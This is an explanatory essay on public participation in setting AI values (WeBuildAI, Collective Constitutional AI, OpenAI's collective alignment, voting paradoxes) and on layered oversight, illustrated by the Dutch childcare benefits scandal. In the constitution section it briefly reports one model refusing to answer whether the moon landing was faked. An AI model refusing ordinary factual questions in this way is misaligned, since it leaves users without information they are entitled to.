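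A much smaller project dealt with real decisions at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose an organisation, such as a food pantry, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, one dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the food. The charity wanted software to spread donations more fairly, but feared that sending food to needier places would mean longer drives.

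For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should receive a donation, given facts such as the travel time and the local poverty rate. The researchers used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities. Fifteen participants also wrote explicit scoring rules, and ten of them decided that the model represented them better than their rules did.

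When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all eligible organisations. The software combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. Participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

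The test in *WeBuildAI* replayed 1,760 past donations. The Gini index of inequality fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the software, on a scale where 0 means every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 means one receives them all. Donations also went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%. Drives became shorter, with a median of 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The dispatchers had evidently been giving up fairness without gaining efficiency. However, a replay cannot show whether volunteers would have agreed to make the new trips.

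The software recommends 12 organisations for each donation and shows how each group ranked them, but a dispatcher makes the final choice. Most participants wanted a dispatcher to decide, because a dispatcher may have information the software lacks, such as one participant's example of a recipient who makes peach pies.

The project gave its participants an unusual amount of influence, but the people who eat the food, who had the most at stake, had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people seldom know how the deliveries work and that the charity did not have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Almost all the participants were white.

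### Principles written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model judge possible answers against a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tested having the public write the list. Anthropic collaborated on the work with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape technology.

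The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

A simple majority vote would have let a large group overrule a small one. The researchers instead had software sort the participants by how they voted, which produced two opinion groups, A and B, and gave each statement a score:

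group-aware consensus = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 90% of A and 20% of B accept a statement, it has the support of 69% of all participants but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement accepted by 85% of each group would have narrowly missed it.

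About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models were equally good at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

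The researchers still made many of the decisions. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, judged which contributions were relevant, and merged and reworded those that passed. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier research had not examined how far models trained in this way follow any particular principle. That leaves the compliance part of the social contract largely unmet.

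The model was an experiment, and Anthropic decides what goes into its products. The company announced its current approach in January 2026 with an 84-page constitution, according to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026). An Anthropic employee who helped write it describes the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026). *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls it frustrating that Anthropic did not take its constitution from public debate after showing that democratic input works.

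### OpenAI asks a thousand people

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Spec. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time.

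That figure is an imperfect measure of public approval of the Spec, because OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the answers. The model that did the ranking had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it might have agreed with people even where the Spec is vague. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

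Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and an AI model did the same separately. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It updated its guidance on political content but, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), did not accept erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences.

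OpenAI argued that participants had judged single answers without weighing wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. This is a fair reason for caution, but it lets the company decide when the public has thought hard enough. Proposals closer to the Spec's highest-ranking rules were also less likely to succeed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

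Work in 2026 has mainly improved how researchers find out what people value. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published a dataset that records the criteria behind people's rankings. Scores based on those criteria could predict rankings the researchers had held back. This could make it easier to turn values into instructions, since an engineer can act on a reason more directly than on a ranking, but it does not change who approves the instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

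### One electorate, three winners

Even if we know exactly what everyone wants, the result can depend on how we combine their preferences. Suppose 100 people connected with a food charity vote on whether donations should go first to the nearest organisation, to the poorest area, or to whoever has waited longest.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 volunteers | Nearest | Poorest | Longest wait |
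| 35 staff of recipient organisations | Poorest | Longest wait | Nearest |
| 25 donors | Longest wait | Nearest | Poorest |

If they compare two options at a time, "nearest" beats "poorest" by 65 to 35, "poorest" beats "longest wait" by 75 to 25, and "longest wait" beats "nearest" by 60 to 40. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

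Each option can win under a reasonable rule:

- If the option with the most first choices wins, it is "nearest", with 40.
- Under the Borda rule, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, "poorest" wins with 110 points. "Nearest" gets 105 and "longest wait" 85.
- If the chair puts "nearest" against "poorest" and then has the winner face "longest wait", the winner is "longest wait".

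The list of options matters too. If the charity drops "longest wait", which came last under the Borda rule, the winner changes to "nearest", which beats "poorest" by 65 to 35. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some power over the result, as OpenAI did when it selected the answers for people to rank.

A cleverer voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

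- It produces a consistent order, whatever the voters' rankings are.
- It puts one option above another if every voter does.
- It orders any two options only by how voters rank those two.
- It does not let one voter dictate the result.

Anthropic's experiment avoided cycles because participants judged each statement separately. But people can approve both "protect free speech" and "avoid offensive content", and the two then conflict when the model has to answer a question where it can't do both. Telling an engineer to follow "society's values" is therefore not enough until somebody has also chosen the options, the voters, how much each vote counts and the rule for combining votes. In most of these projects, the researchers made most of those choices.

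### Are survey answers what people really think?

A person's quick answer to a survey may differ from the one they would give after thinking about it. One of the charity's staff prioritised poor areas when she wrote general rules, but travel time when she compared particular organisations. Both answers were sincere, and she eventually chose the model based on her comparisons. A survey that used only one method would have missed the other answer.

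The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that the public cannot investigate issues or reason about them, because nobody can be well informed about every policy. He wanted the public only to check the use of power, with the help of experts who disagree with one another. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that experts alone cannot dictate a society's values. Leaving facts to experts and values to society is sensible but hard to do in practice. For example, whether a chatbot should write tailored political messages is a question about values, but the answer depends partly on how persuasive the messages are, which is a question for experts.

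Surveys can also collect too little of what people think. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues from the case of school-assignment software that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice. A parent can rank the schools on a list, for example, but can't use the ranking to demand that the city improve the worst ones.

### Can a majority wrong a minority?

Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues found that this preference for higher-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A car that followed the average preference in its country would therefore reproduce an existing injustice.

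*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the public constitution also involves a kind of majority rule. Scoring by group partly answers this objection, because a statement had to do well in both groups. But it protects a minority only if its members vote alike and there are enough of them for the software to treat them as a group. Wheelchair users spread across both groups, for example, could be outvoted in both. The public constitution did ask for accessibility, but people with disabilities should not have to rely on other voters' goodwill.

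Some protections, such as the German commission's rule against distinctions by age, therefore have to hold whatever the vote, as in Green's proposal for government algorithms. Most democracies limit their majorities in a similar way.

### Is it only decoration?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder, with token consultation on the lower rungs and real power on the upper ones. Most AI projects are still on the lower rungs. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) drew on a review of 80 research papers and interviews with 12 of their authors, and found that most projects consulted people about particular details but did not let them make the main design decisions.

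Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects, each of which had to document a way for participants to influence decisions. Even in these, participants most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or govern its use, and seldom helped develop or train the model. The search relied mainly on English and German sources, so it may have missed projects elsewhere. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic governance of their models' values but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

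Consultation without results can also do harm. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if nothing comes of it, and that a company can use their participation to make its own decision look legitimate.

Participation was more than decoration at the food charity, where the participants' models produce the recommendations, and to some extent at OpenAI, which changed its text. But OpenAI could have ignored every answer without breaking any rule. Participants have power only if they can make an organisation do something it does not want to do, and none of these projects gave them that power.

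### Assemblies and parliaments

A citizens' assembly is one reply to the objection about hasty answers. A randomly selected group of people hears from experts, discusses the question for several days and makes recommendations. Members have time to consider side effects and can reject the options on offer. Discussion may also make voting cycles less likely, because majority preferences can't form a cycle if everyone comes to see the options as points on a single scale and prefers those nearer their own position.

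In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global assembly of this kind, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly's judgement but leave it with no obvious way to enforce its decisions. The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to reach binding rules even when governments negotiate for themselves.

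Assemblies may also attract people who want to sabotage them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries which build their own AI models repeatedly draft, test and revise a constitution with public input. In its test, the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the committee's members had good intentions. A stable constitution may still be a bad one, and somebody would still have to choose a trustworthy committee.

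Unlike these consultations, a parliament can pass laws that companies have to follow. Courts can protect minorities from its decisions, and voters can remove its members. Parliaments face voting cycles too, but they choose their procedures in public. A parliament can ban outcomes such as discrimination in lending, require audits, and leave the rest, including a chatbot's principles, to companies and their customers. Green's demand for democratic approval of government algorithms relies on the same kind of public authority.

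Legislation also has limits. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be an obstacle to laws regulating what AI constitutions contain, according to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026). Laws about what software does to loan applicants or pedestrians may be easier to defend than laws about what a company writes in a document.

Legislators may also fail to act. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Austin complains that a few executives and officials are making the decisions without political accountability. The poll results are quick survey answers too, and they don't show which safeguards people want or what they would give up for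 them. An assembly could work that out, but a legislature would have to turn the assembly's answer into law, and a regulator would need the access and staff to check that companies comply.

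## Do the wider loops make up for the failures of the narrow one?

Wider loops can correct faults that a single checker cannot see, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal they took years to do so, and some had helped cause the harm. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. The software that picked out suspicious applications was only one cause, alongside harsh rules, financial targets and court rulings.

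About 583,000 households receive the allowance, according to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The state pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the allowance covers up to 96% of childcare costs for poor families and a third for rich ones, so the poorest parents had the most to repay if they lost it.

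### A score without reasons

From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a "risk classification model", which was trained on past applications to score how likely each new one was to be wrong. The software approved low-scoring applications by itself. It sent those with the highest scores to an official, and the parents' payments stopped. The official could label an application fraudulent but did not know why its score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

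The official therefore had the power to decide but lacked the knowledge to do it well. She could not tell from the score which part of the application to doubt. If she saw only high-scoring applications, she also could not tell whether the model was selecting too many foreigners. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer.

On Amnesty International's reading of the GDPR, the official's review also deprived parents of a legal right, because people are entitled to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when the algorithm decides alone. Parents whom the software had approved could ask how it worked, but those it had flagged could not, because a human had looked at their case. The EU court's 2023 ruling on credit scores might now help the flagged parents if they could show that officials relied heavily on the score.

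### Rules and targets in the benefits office

Even an official who understood the score would have worked under the office's "all or nothing" rule. If a parent had not paid all of her own share of the costs, or a signature was missing, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found that the law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the office that it could instead lower the allowance and judge each case on its merits, but he called the strict reading "arguable", and the office chose that reading.

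A law professor gave the inquiry an example of a milder rule. If a parent could not account for €100 of a €10,000 allowance, the office might have reclaimed 10% of the allowance, or €1,000, and he was convinced that the courts would have agreed. Under the strict rule, the parent owed the full €10,000. If the office also decided that the parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused a repayment plan based on income and required 24 equal monthly instalments of about €417. The office labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people this way from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found the label unjustified by present-day criteria in 94% of cases.

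The office had a financial reason to find parents at fault. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, but it had to recoup that sum every year by cutting benefits it considered wrongly awarded. It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider. Officials assumed that 80% of such a group were in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this.

Managers knew that innocent parents could be caught up in these checks. In March 2017 the office's technical coordinator described its mistakes in one of the group cases and argued for compensation, but the management team refused. As at Uber before its fatal crash, managers had the authority to act but put other goals first.

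### Courts and watchdogs

The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, should have protected parents from the all-or-nothing rule, but its rulings made the rule harder to change. It accepted the rule until October 2019, and parents who went to court often lost there. The benefits office had sought rulings to confirm its approach. In 2012 the state secretary for finance, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, wanted one group of parents to pay only their missing contributions. After a ruling that December, his officials told him that full repayment was now the only legal option.

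The watchdogs were weak or late. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but could not order it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights received complaints for years but began to investigate only after the parliamentary inquiry had reported.

The data protection authority did have binding powers. It opened an investigation in 2019, two years after parents first raised concerns, and in July 2020 it found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have removed its records of dual nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator later fined the tax authority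 €2.75 million.

Amnesty International describes this oversight as fragmented. The parliamentary inquiry's remit covered the rules and the ministers but left out the risk profiles, because the data protection authority had already examined how the office used nationality.

### Parliament and the press

Parliament passed the benefits law in 2005 without a hardship clause, which would have let the office make exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet had argued, in effect, that the office should run like a machine because it had so many payments to make. In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had claimed benefits using fake addresses, and pressure for tougher checks grew. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that MPs and journalists had helped drive the harsh policy. It also found that parliament, the government and the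 courts had all failed to protect people.

MPs and journalists also did much to end the policy. Questions from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws helped persuade Menno Snel, by then state secretary for finance, to accept in June 2019 that the parents in the Ombudsman's case deserved compensation. He let debt collection continue in similar cases until MPs insisted in November that he suspend it.

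The government resigned in January 2021 as a gesture of responsibility (DutchNews.nl, 2021). It regrouped 225 days later, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### More levels can share one blind spot

One objection to the four-level framework is that it is too vague to show which level will fail. In this case, the framework would have directed attention to the official's screen, the office's targets, the split between agencies and the benefits law. But the Netherlands already had managers, courts, regulators and a parliament with responsibilities at these levels, and the framework does not explain how to tell whether they are doing their jobs.

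Xu and Gao also have no evidence yet that the framework improves results. Its defenders can fairly reply that nobody can run a controlled trial on a whole society, and that the framework is useful as a checklist of places to look, even before anyone has measured its effects. But to claim that it makes people safer, they would need smaller studies, such as comparisons of benefits offices that have independent reviewers with similar offices that don't.

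The Dutch case also shows why adding levels of oversight may achieve less than expected. Overseers that share a false assumption can all make the same mistakes, as can banks that use the same software. If four bodies each have a 50% chance of noticing an injustice, all four miss it in one case out of 16 (0.5⁴) when their judgements are independent, but in up to half of cases when they are not.

The Dutch House of Representatives found a shared assumption of this kind. Ministers thought the warnings about high repayments concerned fraudsters, partly because officials presented them that way. The benefits office relied on the court's approval, and the court accepted the office's interpretation of the law. A new level of oversight helps most when the people doing it have different information or different reasons to care, as the Ombudsman and the journalists did.

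### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a decision that many contributed to. Moving oversight outwards adds more contributors, so it could widen the responsibility gap that meaningful human control is supposed to close.

In the Netherlands, for example, the finance ministry ran the benefits office, while the social affairs ministry was responsible for childcare policy. In late 2014 tax officials proposed to reclaim only the contributions that parents had not paid. Eric Wiebes, then state secretary for finance, supported the proposal, but it lapsed because officials at Social Affairs did not want it. A few months earlier, MPs had asked the minister for social affairs, Lodewijk Asscher, about parents facing high repayments, and he had referred them to the state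 secretary for finance. The inquiry found that nobody took responsibility for the whole affair.

A common reply is to make one named person accountable, as British bank regulators do. Since 2016 banks there have had to name a senior manager for each important area of their business. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine the manager or ban her from such posts if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Her responsibility can extend to work that other firms do for the bank. In 2023 regulators fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over its failed move to a new computer system, because he had not made sure that a supplier was ready.

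*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than relying on a human in the loop. In the loan example, the bank's head of lending would then answer for the software's refusals, including those that a hurried loan officer confirmed.

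But naming someone is not enough. The Dutch tax authority already had a state secretary who answered for it to parliament, and both Wiebes and his predecessor in that post testified that they had not known how the office treated groups of parents. The British rule is better here, because a manager who never asked may have failed to take reasonable steps. The named manager also needs authority over everything that causes the harm. The finance ministry could not change childcare policy alone, and a head of lending who cannot change or switch off the software would be a scapegoat.

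### Overseers who depend on the people they oversee

An overseer often has to get its evidence from the organisation it is checking. The Dutch data protection authority said the tax authority had repeatedly misled it. Inside the benefits office, the legal adviser could not give independent advice, and the people who handled parents' objections were not independent of those who had made the first decision. Ministers complained of a "layer of loam" in the tax authority that kept important information from reaching them. The evaluators who now work inside AI companies similarly depend on those companies for access.

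Legal powers can reduce this dependence. The cabinet at first withheld the most important parts of the technical coordinator's memo from parliament. It released the whole document only after the legal advice had been read out at a public hearing of the inquiry, where witnesses testify under oath. Funding also matters, and the second inquiry wanted a larger annual budget for the data protection authority.

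Overseers can also look for evidence from outside the organisation. Parents knew what was happening to them long before ministers did, and they told the Ombudsman, the regulator, the courts and the press. A regulator that counted similar complaints and investigated any sudden rise would not have to wait for the tax authority to report its own mistakes. This works only for harms that people notice, such as stopped payments. A parent could not see that her nationality had raised her score.

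### Slow institutions and fast software

The delays in the Dutch case are long even by the standards of government:

| Warning | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: the government's lawyer describes a milder reading of the law | October 2019: ministers decide to end the all-or-nothing rule | About 10 years |
| 2017: parents raise concerns with the data protection authority | July 2020: it reports that the model discriminated | About 3 years |
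| August 2017: the Ombudsman recommends compensation for one group | By 24 December 2019: 280 of its 287 parents have received it | 28 months |
| June 2019: Snel learns that the office had wrongly treated these parents as potential fraudsters | November 2019: he suspends debt collection in similar cases | 5 months |

AI makes such delays more serious because a company may replace the model behind a product several times a year. A regulator that takes three years may report on software that nobody uses any more. The benefits office retired its risk model in July 2020, the same month the data protection authority published its findings.

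Institutions do not have to be as fast as the software if they can stop the harm before they fully understand it, as the Chicago exchange did in the flash crash. Snel could have suspended debt collection in June 2019 and investigated afterwards. This would have mattered more to parents than a faster report, because they could lose their car or home to debt collection.

Rules about outcomes also last longer than rules about a particular model. If parliament had adopted a hardship clause in 2005, it would have taken effect eight years before the risk model existed and applied to every later version. But to write such rules, legislators have to foresee the kind of harm. Unfair repayments were foreseeable, and the Council of State, which also advises on draft laws, had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. Legislators will find it harder to write rules for things that AI systems have never done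 before.

### Human-centred for whom?

People also disagree about the label "human-centred". *Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the confusion to the term's origin in design, where the human at the centre is the user of a product. Policy documents borrowed the term and mostly use it to mean respect for human rights, without specifying what it requires of a government. Sigfrids and colleagues warn that such a vague term invites "ethics washing", in which an organisation cites its ethical principles but changes nothing. They want governments to consider communities and society as well as users.

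In the Dutch case, the choice of human makes a practical difference:

- The *user* was the official, who needed a screen that explained the score.
- She was also a *worker*, in an office that had to recoup the cost of its own checks.
- *Citizens*, or at least many of their representatives, wanted a hard line on fraud.
- The parents were *rights-holders*, entitled to equal treatment whatever the majority wanted.

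Even if the tax authority had given officials a better screen and faithfully carried out the public's wishes, it could still have ruined innocent parents. Anyone who calls a system human-centred should therefore say which people it serves and what happens when their interests conflict. For decisions about benefits, the rights of the people affected should limit what other groups can ask for.

Other critics object to putting humans alone at the centre. The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse, for example, have argued that AI ethics should also include animals, which AI affects when it helps to run factory farms. This is a good objection to AI serving only human needs, but not to keeping AI under human direction, since people can require the systems they direct to protect animals.

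### What one level can do for another

A wider level can replace an individual checker when the fault lies in the system rather than in a single file. The data protection authority could examine the model and find that it used nationality. Ministers could end the all-or-nothing rule for everyone. An official with plenty of time and a full explanation of each score could not have done either, although she might have cleared more innocent parents.

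People at a distance cannot replace someone who examines a case properly before the harm is done. One conversation might have fixed a missing signature. Once the office treated it as fraud, families lost homes and jobs, and no later ruling could fully undo that. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who were still fighting to get their children back from foster care three years after the government resigned.

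Correction by the wider loops can also be crude. The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. Amnesty International objected that the fixed sum took no account of individual cases or of discrimination by the model. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reported that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 people who were not victims. With a flat payment, officials don't have to work out each family's losses, but they still have to examine individual cases to establish who was harmed.

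To address faults in the system, the second inquiry's committee recommended testing laws against the constitution, safeguarding the use of data and strengthening the regulator. For individual cases, it recommended easier access to legal aid and a right to personal contact with the government.
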